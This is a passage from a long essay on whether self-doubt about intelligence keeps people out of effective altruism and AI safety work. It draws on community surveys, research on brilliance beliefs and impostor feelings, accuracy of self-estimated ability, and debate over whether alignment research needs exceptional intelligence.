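In early 2021 Linda Linsefors surveyed people interested in AI safety for AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers to the field. Respondents could list anything they wanted help with. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* answers many of their requests, including those for reading lists, experienced collaborators, decent pay, and a cure for problems with executive function (planning tasks and getting them done). One respondent wanted employers to explain in detail what they looked for in a safety researcher. The reply was that nobody knew exactly what the work required, though some people had made educated guesses.

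None of the published wishes is for more intelligence, but the list includes only wishes that had a useful answer, and a wish for more intelligence has none. The survey is better evidence that many people lacked information. Someone who had helped run the survey recalled, in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, that a substantial share of respondents, perhaps 20 to 70 per cent, had asked for help that already existed. The commenter also estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. The sample therefore included many people who knew the field mainly from what they had seen online, as Addy knew much of effective altruism.

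The same analysis summarises Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 AI researchers. Only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Some thought it important and said they would work on it, while others felt unqualified. The summary doesn't give the number who felt unqualified, and they could have meant that they lacked knowledge or that they lacked talent. Still, they were professional AI researchers, so even people with closely related expertise can consider themselves unqualified.

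The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is much larger, with roughly 1,850 respondents in its 2024 wave, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* In earlier waves, the obstacles to involvement that people mentioned most often included the shortage of EA jobs, having no close friends in the movement, and not knowing how to contribute. Any of those answers could come from someone who feels not smart enough or from someone who has never doubted their intelligence.

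Most respondents in 2024 were fairly satisfied with the community, giving it an average of 7.11 out of 10, close to the 2020 figure. About 37 per cent said that their experience of EA had improved their mental health, and 14 per cent said that it had made it worse. Highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged members to say it had made their mental health worse (18 per cent against 9 per cent), but they were also more likely to report an improvement. Men were a little more satisfied with the community than everyone else (7.24 against 6.88).

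People asked about their dissatisfaction with EA have mostly raised subjects other than intelligence. *Updates on community health survey results* describes a Rethink Priorities survey from the winter of 2023–24 in which 41 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership. In data from about the same time, 22 per cent of people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction mentioned the movement's choice of causes, and 16 per cent mentioned its focus on AI and other existential risks. Some people also say they dislike EA's elitism and exclusivity, but a complaint about elitism can be about money, manners or famous universities rather than intelligence.

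A poll by Yi-Yang (2025), *What's your experience with elitism in EA?*, came closer to the subject. It asked EA Forum members to vote on pairs of opposing statements in thirteen areas. One statement was "I feel invisible and inadequate in EA". Its description began "I wish I was smarter, more competent, more accomplished" and went on to mention other people's grants, popularity on the Forum, exclusive retreats and ultra-marathons. People might have agreed with only one of these in mind, so the votes could not show how many felt unintelligent. Yi-Yang also warned that the poll would attract active Forum users and people with strong feelings about elitism. The numbers were small too. Two days after the poll opened, a reader counted 35 votes agreeing with one of its statements and 56 disagreeing.

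One commenter on the poll thought it had missed the most common problem, which is that people who feel judged in EA are often judging themselves. The commenter thought EA's ideas and habits make it easier for people to do this, even when nobody else is criticising them. A survey about how members treat one another would not measure this self-judgement.

A more basic problem is that surveys of members miss the people who left. Suppose that 1,000 people join in a year and 300 of them feel not smart enough. Half of those 300 leave, along with a tenth of the other 700. A survey of everyone who remained would find that 150 people out of 780, or 19 per cent, had the feeling, compared with 30 per cent of those who joined. These numbers are invented, but the survey figure will be too low whenever the feeling makes people more likely to leave. People who stay but feel they don't really belong may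 also be less likely to fill in the survey. In 2024, 86 per cent of respondents expected to still be involved in three years, but that is weak evidence about how many newcomers leave.

*Retention in EA* asked roughly 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups outside universities, why members leave. They listed an inability to contribute, poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events such as having a child, and burnout or poor mental health. "Inability to contribute" might cover people who thought they weren't bright enough, but it also describes people who couldn't find a job. The organisers were also reporting what they had seen or heard, and someone who quietly stopped coming to meetings may never have told them why.

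### What members value, and what they think others value

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active members of EA and 125 alignment researchers. This is the best evidence on how people in these communities regard intelligence. AE Studio asked respondents which single quality makes a person most effective, and how they thought their community would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many others would choose high intelligence, and underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic, collaboration, and people skills.

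*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that EA members overestimated the share of members who chose intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. For example, if 20 per cent had chosen it, members would have guessed about 50 per cent. The paper reports a smaller overestimate among alignment researchers, but Berg and colleagues give the same factor in their version about alignment researchers alone, so the figure for that group is uncertain.

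Psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold one view but believe that most others hold another. It could easily make self-doubt worse. Someone who works hard and gets on well with colleagues, but thinks everybody else puts intelligence first, will feel that the community doesn't value their main strengths. They are also unlikely to learn otherwise, because the people around them have made the same mistake.

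The survey company suggested that members see high intelligence as necessary but not sufficient, and believe that others see it as nearly sufficient. This would offer limited comfort to someone who doubts their intelligence, because they would still need enough of it. Asking which single quality matters most doesn't show how much intelligence is enough. Professional basketball players might well choose practice, even though nearly all of them are very tall. In a group already selected for intelligence, people may notice work ethic more because it varies more.

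Respondents may also have been describing what the community rewards. On another question, they expected other EA members to rate AI risk as more promising than those members did, and their predictions matched where the largest funders had put their money. They might likewise have inferred the community's view of intelligence from the people it hires and admires. If so, they were wrong about the average member's opinion but could have been right about employers' opinions, which matter more to an applicant. About 18 per cent of the alignment researchers said they led or helped to lead an organisation. AE Studio published the anonymised data, so readers should be able to check whether those people gave different answers.

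Even the gap depends on who replied. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of the people who filled in the survey. If those people were unusual, accurate predictions would have looked like mistakes. This may have happened with AI risk. In the comments, a researcher from Rethink Priorities objected that much larger surveys had found strong support for work on AI risk, particularly among the most engaged members. The survey's organisers replied that they had asked different questions of a different sample, but agreed that respondents' predictions were closer to those earlier results than respondents' own views were. Nobody has asked a larger sample the question about intelligence, so there is no similar check on it.

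AE Studio recruited almost all its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One commenter took the survey partly to raise money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers that was short of funds, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Another suspected that the sample was mostly junior. The organisers replied that about 80 per cent of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for over a year. They also said their main results held up when they filtered the sample in different ways.

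These problems make the figure of 2.5 unreliable, but they would have to be severe to remove so large a gap entirely. People in EA, and probably in alignment research, therefore seem to think their peers care more about intelligence than those peers say they do.

### Academic fields that prize brilliance

The Singularity Institute told potential recruits that the best programmers alive might not be good enough, and several readers later said this had put them off. Psychologists have studied whether messages of this kind deter people more generally. Their work covers academic fields and mostly concerns women's participation, so it applies to effective altruism and AI safety only by analogy.

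The central finding comes from *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions across Academic Disciplines*, a 2015 paper in *Science* by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues. They surveyed 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from 30 disciplines at American research universities. Respondents rated how far they agreed, and how far others in their field would agree, with statements such as that being a top scholar in their subject takes a special aptitude that can't be taught. Other statements gave more credit to effort. The researchers averaged the answers within each discipline to score its brilliance belief, the belief that success depends on raw talent that can't be taught.

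Disciplines with stronger brilliance beliefs awarded fewer of their doctorates to women. The correlation was −0.60, so differences in belief could statistically account for about 36 per cent of the variation between disciplines in the share of women. The pattern also held within the sciences and within the humanities and social sciences, where the share of women varies widely. In 2011, women earned about half of American doctorates in molecular biology but under a fifth in physics, and over 70 per cent in art history but under 35 per cent in philosophy. The researchers also measured how many hours people worked, how selective the disciplines were, and how much the work called for systematic thinking as opposed to understanding people. None of these predicted the share of women as well as brilliance beliefs did.

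Their explanation is that many people associate brilliance with men more than with women, so in a discipline whose members think it requires brilliance, women may doubt that they belong and others may doubt them too. Black Americans face a similar stereotype about intelligence, and disciplines where this belief was strong also had fewer Black doctoral graduates, as one would expect if such stereotypes were responsible.

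A different measure gave a similar result. Daniel Storage and colleagues (2016) counted how often students used the words "brilliant" and "genius" in over 14 million reviews of their teachers on the website RateMyProfessors. Disciplines where students used those words more often had fewer women and fewer Black Americans among their doctoral graduates. The students weren't writing for a study, so this pattern can't come from the wording of a questionnaire or from who chose to answer it.

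*Field-specific ability beliefs as an explanation for gender differences in academics' career trajectories* (Anikó Hannák and colleagues, 2023) examined individual careers. It combined the survey scores with public profiles from ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identifier. Its analyses each covered between about 87,000 and 364,000 people. Women were under-represented among people entering disciplines with strong brilliance beliefs and over-represented among people leaving them. The 2015 study could not distinguish entry from exit because it only showed how many women had doctorates in each discipline.

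### The objection that the beliefs are accurate

Physicists may say that their subject needs unusual ability because it does. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued this in *Perceptions of Required Ability Act as a Proxy for Actual Required Ability in Explaining the Gender Gap* (2015), published a few days after the *Science* paper. He compared disciplines by their applicants' scores on the GRE, the standard entrance test for American graduate schools. A discipline's average mathematics score correlated with its share of women at −0.82, considerably more strongly than brilliance beliefs did. He thought that academics' beliefs about the need for talent were mostly a rough measure of how much mathematical ability their disciplines required, and that this requirement explained the shortage of women.

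The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn made a similar case in a formal comment in *Science* later that year. When they reran the original analysis with test scores added, including measures of mathematical ability, brilliance beliefs no longer made a significant difference to the share of women.

Cimpian and Leslie replied that the new analysis suffered from collinearity. When two factors rise and fall together, their effects are hard to separate statistically, and the estimates become unstable. This is especially likely with only 30 disciplines to compare. They argued that Ginther and Kahn had included several test-score measures that overlapped far beyond the usual limits, and that brilliance beliefs still predicted the share of women in analyses that avoided this overlap.

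Comparing disciplines probably can't settle this. Mathematical demands and brilliance beliefs tend to go together, so the comparison depends heavily on the few disciplines where they don't. Philosophy, the best-known example, has some of the strongest brilliance beliefs and relatively few women, although its applicants score far below those in physics on mathematics tests. Mathematics alone doesn't easily explain that, but philosophy is only one discipline. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of natural talent, because they depend on schooling, practice and who has already decided not to apply.

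The argument is also about why women are scarce in some disciplines, while someone writing a job advertisement for a research organisation needs to know how the wording will affect applicants. If a job really does need ability that only one applicant in fifty has, saying so may still put off some of the people who have it, because they don't know they do. Whether AI safety research needs rare talent is a separate question.

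### Changing the message

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by changing how a job is described while keeping the job the same. Lin Bian and colleagues (2018), including Leslie and Cimpian, ran six such experiments for *Messages about brilliance undermine women's interest in educational and professional opportunities*. People read about opportunities such as internships, university subjects and jobs. Some read that success required brilliance, while others read descriptions that emphasized other qualities, such as effort and dedication. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so differences in readers' mathematical ability can't explain the results.

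The descriptions that called for brilliance made women less interested, relative to men. Women also expected to feel more anxious and less at home in those settings, which helped explain their lower interest. This is the strongest evidence that talk of brilliance can put people off. But the participants were only rating written descriptions, and people often say they would or wouldn't like a job but behave differently when the job is real. The experiments also don't show whether the women who lost interest would have been good at the work.

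Melis Muradoglu and colleagues' *Women—particularly underrepresented minority women—and early-career academics feel like impostors in fields that value brilliance* (2022) is the largest study of impostor feelings in this line of research. It draws on survey answers from 4,870 academics, from graduate students to tenured professors, in more than 80 fields at nine American research universities. The more people in a field believed that success required brilliance, the more women in that field felt like impostors. This link was strongest among women from ethnic groups under-represented in universities. People with stronger impostor feelings also felt they belonged less and were less confident of succeeding in future.

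Early-career academics also felt more like impostors in fields that valued brilliance. This may be the most relevant result in the literature for effective altruism and AI safety, because many of their newcomers are students or recent graduates, and the effect doesn't depend on being a woman. But the data are correlational. Fields that prize brilliance might produce more impostor feelings, attract people already prone to them, or be harder to get a permanent job in. The survey reached only people still in universities, so it will have missed anyone whose impostor feelings had driven them out.

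Most of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Cimpian co-wrote every study here that reports harm from brilliance beliefs, and Leslie co-wrote most of them. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the studies use quite different methods, but a large replication by a team with no stake in the theory would add more than another study by the same people.

### Carrying the findings over to effective altruism and AI safety

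There are good reasons to expect something similar in these communities. AI safety draws heavily on mathematics, physics and computer science, and effective altruism on philosophy and economics, so many members were trained in fields where the belief that success requires brilliance is strong. The early pages about seed AI programmers made that belief explicit. The 2024 survey suggests that members still think their peers prize intelligence above other qualities. Newcomers may respond to what they think the community believes, even if they are wrong about it.

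The share of women in AI safety is also low, as the theory predicts. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, compared with about two to one among the EA members. But this is weak support for the theory, because alignment research recruits from software engineering and physics, where most people are men. Recruiting from those fields would produce a similar ratio even if nobody in alignment research mentioned brilliance.

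The analogy is also weaker because the experiments compared women's interest with men's, and several of the people who doubted their intelligence in forum posts were men. The stereotype that Leslie and her colleagues describe can't explain why a man with a good degree rules himself out, though he may feel excluded for other reasons, such as his class, university or test scores. Another difference is that a person choosing a doctoral subject has dozens to pick from and can be equally happy in another. Someone who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to apply even if the advertisement makes them nervous, so the wording might matter less to them. But if it did put them off, it might hurt more, because they would be giving up something they thought was important.

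An organisation could test fairly cheaply whether talk of brilliance deters good applicants. It could show half of the visitors to its jobs page an advertisement that asks for exceptional intelligence, and the other half one that describes the tasks and the skills they require. It would then compare how many people applied in each group and how well they did on a test, marked by someone who didn't know which version each applicant had seen. If the version describing the tasks brought in more good applicants, talk of brilliance had been deterring people the organisation wanted. If it brought in more applicants but no more good ones, it would only have added to the marking.

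## How well do people judge their own ability?

People who rule themselves out of a field are relying on their own estimate of their ability. Psychologists have compared such estimates with test scores since at least 1915 and found that the two agree only loosely.

### Self-estimates and intelligence tests

Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, combined 154 results from 41 studies in which people estimated their own cognitive ability and also took a test of it. The average correlation between estimates and test scores was 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that the two share about 11 per cent of their variation (0.33 squared).

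Someone guessing a stranger's IQ with no information should say 100, and would typically be wrong by about 15 points. If the stranger told them how intelligent they thought they were, the typical error would fall only to about 14 points, even if the guesser made the best possible use of this. A good intelligence test has a typical error of about five points.

Later research has found similar results. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), the largest meta-analysis so far, covered 36,833 people and found a correlation of 0.30. It also repeated the calculation in nearly 5,000 ways, varying which results to include and how to analyse them, and 96 per cent of these gave a clear positive correlation. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found a somewhat weaker correlation of 0.23 among 3,688 people.

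Suppose a woman rates her own ability one standard deviation below the average self-rating in her group, so about 84 per cent of the others rate themselves higher. With a correlation of 0.33, her expected ability is 0.33 × (−1) = −0.33, or a third of a standard deviation below the group's average. The abilities of people with the same self-rating vary around that point, with a spread of √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 0.94. To be above average, she has to be more than 0.33 above her expected ability, which is 0.35 of that spread (0.33 ÷ 0.94). In a normal distribution this happens about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if her self-rating contained no information. Her low self-rating is therefore some evidence that she is below average, but concluding that she is would be wrong more than a third of the time.

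The calculation assumes that both measures are normally distributed and linearly related, and that the test measures the ability she cares about. An intelligence test measures research ability only indirectly. The calculation also compares her self-rating with other people's self-ratings, not with their real ability. This matters because people tend to rate themselves too highly. In a group where nearly everyone claims to be well above average, claiming to be average is a low self-rating.

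Her group may also be a selected one, like the applicants to a research organisation. People in such a group differ less in ability, which normally weakens any correlation with ability. If the spread of ability in her group is 70 per cent of the population's, a correlation of 0.33 should shrink to about 0.24, and her chance of being above the group's average rises to about 40 per cent.

The evidence on students doesn't support this. Freund and Kasten expected a weaker correlation in student samples but found no significant difference, while *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* reports a stronger one. This may be because students get a lot of feedback on their work, and because psychology students, who often take part in these studies, know more than most people about ability tests. But a typical group of students is much less selected than the staff of an AI safety laboratory, so the correlation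 among those staff could be higher or lower. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, the woman's chance of being above average is between about 33 and 42 per cent.

### Which judgements are more reliable

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, looked beyond intelligence and combined 22 meta-analyses on subjects including sport, medicine and office work. The average correlation between self-evaluation and performance was 0.29. The highest, 0.63, was for competence in a language, where learners constantly find out whether they are right. The lowest, 0.09, was for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, a judgement people make often but seldom get feedback on.

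Specific self-evaluations were more accurate than general ones (0.28 against 0.18), and people judged themselves better on simple tasks than on complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Familiarity helped a little. Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test the differences for statistical significance, but all were in the expected direction.

"Am I smart enough for AI safety?" is a general question about complex work that the person has usually never done. On this evidence, people will answer it less accurately than "Can I get this experiment to run?" or "Did I understand that proof?" Both meta-analyses of intelligence also found that people judge their numerical ability more accurately than their general intelligence, probably because school arithmetic has right and wrong answers. So a student who has struggled with mathematics for years has better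 grounds for doubt than one who just feels slow in conversation, though school arithmetic is very different from research mathematics.

A correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Other studies find that overrating is more common, but that many people underrate themselves. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* compared 414 self-assessments with actual scores and found that 206 were too high, 137 too low and 71 exactly right.

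People's errors in judging themselves also depend on their ability. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found that the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves by about 37 percentile points and the highest-scoring quarter underestimated themselves by about 20. Much of this pattern needs no psychological explanation, because when self-ratings are only loosely related to ability, people at the bottom have little room to underestimate themselves and people at the top have little room to overestimate themselves. That alone would make the two errors about equal, so the difference between 37 and 20 suggests that people in general also overrate themselves by roughly nine points.

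Very able people often underrate themselves, but most people who rate themselves low are not in the top quarter, as the 36 per cent in the example shows.

Women and people who worry easily may have reason to adjust their estimates of their own ability upwards. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites research in which women underestimated their IQ by more than six points, and an earlier meta-analysis in which people who worry easily gave lower estimates of their intelligence. Alignment researchers score above average on this tendency to worry, so their self-ratings may be lower than those in other fields, although nobody seems to have compared them with test scores.

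### Joining a stronger group

Even someone who judges their rank correctly can feel much less able after changing groups. For example, a graduate at the 95th percentile of the population is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose he joins a research community whose average is two standard deviations above the population mean, and whose own standard deviation is 0.7 times the population's. His position in the new group is (1.645 − 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.51, near its 31st percentile. He used to be the most able person in a typical room of twenty, but about fourteen of every twenty people in the new group are ahead of him.

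He is not far behind the others, since his IQ is about 125 and the average member's is 130. But his rank has changed so much that he can feel he has discovered something about himself. The figures for the group are invented, and nobody has tested a representative sample of people in effective altruism or AI safety.

He may also be comparing himself with only part of the group. If he mostly notices conference speakers and popular writers, and they average 2.5 standard deviations above the population mean with the same spread of 0.7, he would be near the 11th percentile among them. Addy, who got on well with the people she met but felt out of place online, may have made a similar comparison.

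When two students are equally able, the one at the more selective school tends to have a lower opinion of their own academic ability. Herbert Marsh and John Parker named this the big-fish-little-pond effect in 1984. Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau reported the same pattern in 2003 among more than 100,000 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries. Those students were comparing themselves with schoolmates, so the effect could be larger or smaller among adults choosing a cause or an employer.

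In Freund and Kasten's analysis, people estimated their ability more accurately when researchers asked them to compare themselves with a named group, but the newer meta-analysis found no such advantage after adjusting for other differences between studies. The group a person sees every day may also be the wrong comparison for the decision they face. A commenter on *Countering imposter syndrome*, a 2019 EA Forum post, wrote that people who worry about keeping someone more competent out of a competitive job should compare themselves with those who couldn't get the job, not with their colleagues. The weakest member of a team can still be better than anyone else who applied.

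### The impostor phenomenon

Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes, two American psychotherapists, introduced the idea of the impostor phenomenon in a 1978 paper about high-achieving women who attributed their success to causes other than ability. Clance later clarified that the phenomenon was not a disorder, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it.

In 1985 she published a questionnaire of 20 statements, such as "I avoid evaluations if possible and have a dread of others evaluating me". People rate how true each one is of them from 1 to 5, so total scores run from 20 to 100. Many researchers count anyone who scores 62 or more as an impostor, but others use 61 or 63, or the average or median score of their own sample. If they use the median, about half of any sample will count as impostors.

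Such choices largely explain the wide range of estimates that Bravata and colleagues found. For example, in a survey of 159 chiropractors, *Prevalence of the imposter phenomenon among chiropractors in South Africa* found that about 67 per cent scored at least 41, the threshold for "moderate" impostor experiences, but only 26 per cent scored at least 62.

In *Why we should move beyond treating the Impostor Phenomenon as categorical construct*, Brauer (2026) argues that researchers should report average scores instead of counting impostors. He combined 137 samples with 22,552 participants and found an average score of 59.3, just below the usual cut-off. Scores cluster around that average in a roughly normal distribution, with no gap between people who have the phenomenon and people who don't. If researchers find that half of all medical students have impostor syndrome, they may have found little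 more than that half of them score above average. Students and employees had almost identical scores, which doesn't support the idea that the feeling is mainly a problem of the student years.

The questionnaire also doesn't measure how good anyone's work is. Someone who really is struggling could agree with most of its statements, so a high score shows that a person feels like a fraud but not that the feeling is mistaken.

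### How Luisa Rodriguez tested her doubts

Luisa Rodriguez wrote for 80,000 Hours that she had felt like an impostor since her first year at university. Her test scores were in the bottom half for that university, which she thought was well out of her league, and she decided that her admission was a fluke. This was partly a reference-group effect, because she was comparing herself with the other students there and may have been right about her rank among them.

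She then explained away a decade of success. She was the only first-year student in her biology department to get a research internship at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, and thought she had tricked someone by sounding smart. When she won her sociology department's award for top performer, she put it down to the professors thinking she was nice. Her articles on nuclear war got a lot of praise and some criticism, and she took the criticism as proof that her work was full of mistakes.

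To keep this up, she had to believe two contradictory things: that she was terrible at her job but brilliant at seeming good at it, and that her colleagues were exceptionally intelligent, much more than she was, but not enough to notice she was a fake. Success made her more ashamed, because it meant she was fooling more people in more important jobs.

The belief affected her work. She worked such long hours that she nearly burned out and developed a repetitive strain injury that still flared up four years later. She filled her reports with so many caveats that readers couldn't tell what she thought. As a researcher for MacAskill, she held back drafts for months, so she missed his comments when they would have been most useful. She turned down a chance to make grants to reduce the risk of nuclear winter because she didn't want to find out that she was bad at it.

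After she became MacAskill's chief of staff, her anxiety grew worse and she had her first major episode of depression. A friend suggested that impostor syndrome might be the biggest limit on what she could achieve. She was sure this was wrong, because other people had impostor syndrome and she was "an actual imposter". But she thought the possibility was important enough to look into, and began cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people examine and test the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going.

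Her therapist pointed out that her ways of protecting herself also kept her from learning anything. As long as she secretly worked extra hours, she could credit any praise to the hours. So they planned some experiments. She would cut the unnecessary caveats from her next report, show her manager an early draft, take on a project she might not do well, tell her manager exactly how long her work had taken, and ask for criticism.

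Some of the results were reassuring. Her manager didn't complain about how long the work took, and people liked a podcast interview she had been sure was terrible. But when she asked her manager for negative feedback, she got substantial criticism of her research ability, which felt "kind of devastating". She came to see herself as a good but not phenomenal researcher who was pretty great at project management and data analysis.

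Her doubts were therefore partly right. She was wrong to think she was a fraud, but research was not her greatest strength, and reassurance alone would not have taught her that. Her doubts also didn't go away completely, and she still delayed sharing early drafts of her article about the experience.

The version that 80,000 Hours (2022) shared on the EA Forum also tells other people's stories. Laura Pomarius thought everyone at her first EA conference was far more impressive than she was. People in the community persuaded her to apply for four jobs, which led to four interviews, three trials and two offers. MacAskill worried that he wasn't smart enough for his work, and when Rodriguez reminded him of his papers in leading philosophy journals, he couldn't quite believe he had written them. These stories show that capable people can seriously doubt their ability. But because everyone in the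 article had succeeded by the time it appeared, we can't use it to estimate how many people who doubt themselves are capable.

Another Forum member recommends collecting as much honest feedback as possible, including criticism. At the end of a week, they can usually assess their work sensibly, noting perhaps two mistakes, one late task and a big project finished. Then they panic and decide that the mistakes were awful and the project was poor. If their supervisor later mentions the same two mistakes and the same success, they have a reason to trust their first assessment. Unexpected criticism is useful too, because it shows them what to look out for next time. A friend's assurance that they are clever helps much less, because they assume the friend is being kind or hasn't noticed the problem yet. With honest feedback, they still feel like an impostor, but less strongly.

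### The case for taking the doubt seriously

In *Imposter syndrome is not always irrational*, a 2025 Forum post, VictorW argues that feeling like an impostor often has a real basis in experience. A woman who fears that her colleagues will reject her when they discover her faults may have had a parent, a teacher or a group of friends do that. A colleague who has never had that experience will think she is out of touch with reality. VictorW compares her to someone who avoids parks because a dog attacked them as a child. Telling that person the park is safe will not remove the fear.

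The longer article behind the post, *A neurodivergent take on imposter syndrome*, also argues that success doesn't always show how capable someone is. Suppose a woman founds a company that does well, and she receives awards and invitations to speak. The company might have failed without one chance meeting, or might have succeeded in that market even if her skills were mediocre. She can't rerun the year to find out, so she is right to be unsure how good she is.

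This is a sound argument for uncertainty, but people who feel like impostors are often certain that they are frauds, as Rodriguez was. If luck plays a large part in results, success is weak evidence of skill and failure is weak evidence of incompetence, so it is inconsistent to discount only one's successes. The founder could get better evidence than her awards, for example by asking an experienced accountant to look over her financial plan.

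VictorW also thinks that trying to correct people's thoughts misses the point, because the distress is partly a bodily response to a perceived threat. Rodriguez's experience suggests this claim is too strong, although hers is only one case. Her therapy changed what she did as well as what she thought, and the results of her experiments gave her evidence besides other people's encouragement.

One commenter asked VictorW whether a habit that now does harm is irrational even if it once protected the person. VictorW replied that calling a habit irrational seldom helps anyone change, and that it is more useful to ask what led to the behaviour and what the person could realistically do differently. That seems like good advice on how to treat someone in distress, but a person deciding whether to apply for a job still has to know whether their low opinion of themselves is accurate.

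### Telling a mistaken doubt from a correct one

A doubt deserves more trust if some possible result would have removed it. Before she began her experiments, Rodriguez explained away every success, so she would have believed just as strongly that she was a fraud if she had been excellent. Her belief was therefore very weak evidence about her ability. Her later conclusion that she was a good but not outstanding researcher deserves more trust, because it came from a manager who had read her work and could have judged it differently.

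One way to test a doubt is to write down predictions. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay does this when applying for jobs, noting perhaps a 10 per cent chance of reaching the next round. If someone gives themselves 10 per cent on each of twenty applications, they should expect to get through on about two. If they get through on eight, they have been underrating their chances, but if they get through on only one or two, their low estimate was about right.

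It also matters whether the person has really tried. The member who asked *When is it impostor syndrome? When should you give up?* checks whether they made a full attempt at a goal and failed, or mostly avoided it for fear of failing. Failure after a full attempt, with decent teaching and enough time, is evidence about ability, while failure after avoiding the work is mainly evidence about the fear. Even a full attempt can fail through bad luck or a poor supervisor, so several failures at similar tasks are much stronger evidence than one.

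The same member raised the harder case of someone who has tried several times, but never with full conviction, and doesn't know whether they will ever get past the fear. Such a person may have the ability and still be a bad fit for the job, at least for now. They can try something else without first settling whether the problem is ability or fear. The Forum member who recommended collecting feedback knew of someone who left academic research for operations (running an organisation day to day), turned out to be great at it, and felt much less like an impostor afterwards.

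## Does AI safety research need exceptional intelligence?

People in AI safety disagree about how much ability the research requires. Some think that people below a certain level of ability could make no useful progress on the hardest conceptual problems in alignment, and that nearly everyone now in the field is below that level. Others think that careful, persistent people who are not geniuses already do much of the useful research.

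An intelligence threshold would mean that people below it create nothing of value, however many of them there are and however long they work. This is a much stronger claim than saying that talented people achieve more. One LessWrong commenter assumed that a fifth of alignment researchers create four-fifths of the value. If so, the average researcher in the top fifth creates 16 times as much as the average researcher in the rest (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, against 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25). But the rest still create a fifth of the total, so someone who is probably among them may have good reason to carry on.

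### The case for a threshold

In one LessWrong discussion, a reader guessed that alignment takes significantly more brainpower than building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), mainly because alignment researchers lack comparable feedback. Researchers can measure whether a change makes an AI more capable, but they can't test whether it will keep the same goals as it becomes much more intelligent, because the more intelligent system doesn't exist yet. The reader added that capabilities work seems to speed up when people put more resources into it, while alignment work so far has barely done so.

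The reader also offered personal experience, without expecting it to persuade anyone. They considered themselves "really smart" but "too dumb to even really get started". They had worked with more intelligent people who, as far as they could tell, were failing too. Understanding the problem seemed to take years of working through wrong preconceptions and bad ideas, and few people could stay focused for that long. They thought success depended on more than intelligence, but that there was some threshold effect.

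The point about feedback is the stronger part of this case. An ordinary researcher with good feedback can try a hundred things and keep the three that work. When good feedback isn't available, someone has to recognise good ideas by reasoning alone, and a mistake can go unnoticed for years. Poor feedback also makes it harder for people to tell whether they are above or below an intelligence threshold.

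The personal experience is weaker evidence. An intelligence threshold would be easier to identify if people above it succeeded and people below it failed, but everyone in this account fails. They may all be below the threshold, or the problem may need another decade, a different approach, or an experiment that nobody can run yet.

Another commenter shared the guess about the threshold but doubted that it showed how hard the problem was for society. Discovering Newton's laws of motion, Maxwell's equations or Shannon's information theory probably took more intelligence than helping to invent a decent steam engine or rocket. But engines and rockets seemed harder for society to produce, because they took more hours of work and probably more frustration and personal risk. The first commenter agreed, and guessed that alignment was hard in both ways.

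This would leave plenty for other people to do, just as a rocket programme employs thousands of engineers who could never have discovered Maxwell's equations. Engineers can start now if the ideas they already have are enough to make AI systems safer. But if they first need a theory that nobody has found, much of their work may turn out to be useless, however well they do it.

Yudkowsky said in a podcast interview that alignment would not be solved in a few years. He hoped for some way of enhancing human intelligence, though he doubted there would be time for genetic engineering. If he is right, almost everyone lacks the intelligence the problem requires, including the researchers who make newcomers feel inadequate. Feeling less able than those researchers would then be a poor reason to leave the problem to them.

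### Why genius might not be enough

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on who can do alignment research is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He argued that funders could not expect great alignment work from paying celebrated geniuses in other fields $5 million each. In his view, such people had made their names in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad, and they might do less well where it is hard. They had also chosen fields where others would notice their genius, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lacked the particular abilities that alignment needs, because those abilities are rare.

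He thought they lacked the ability to notice fatal difficulties without someone else pointing them out. He called this ability "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and said he didn't know how to train it in other people. He thought it probably had something to do with "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He also said that a "core alignment researcher" had to be able to write his list from scratch, unprompted, rather than just read it and agree with it.

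Readers of the 2002 page about seed AI programmers had imagined that they needed olympiad medals. Even those medals would not be enough by the standard of *AGI Ruin*. But Yudkowsky also accepted that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading, were more likely to make core contributions than "a random bloke off the street". Later in the list, he described a world that survives, in which half the people going into string theory had moved to alignment instead and "made real progress there". He evidently thought that people of ordinary academic brilliance could achieve something if enough of them started early enough.

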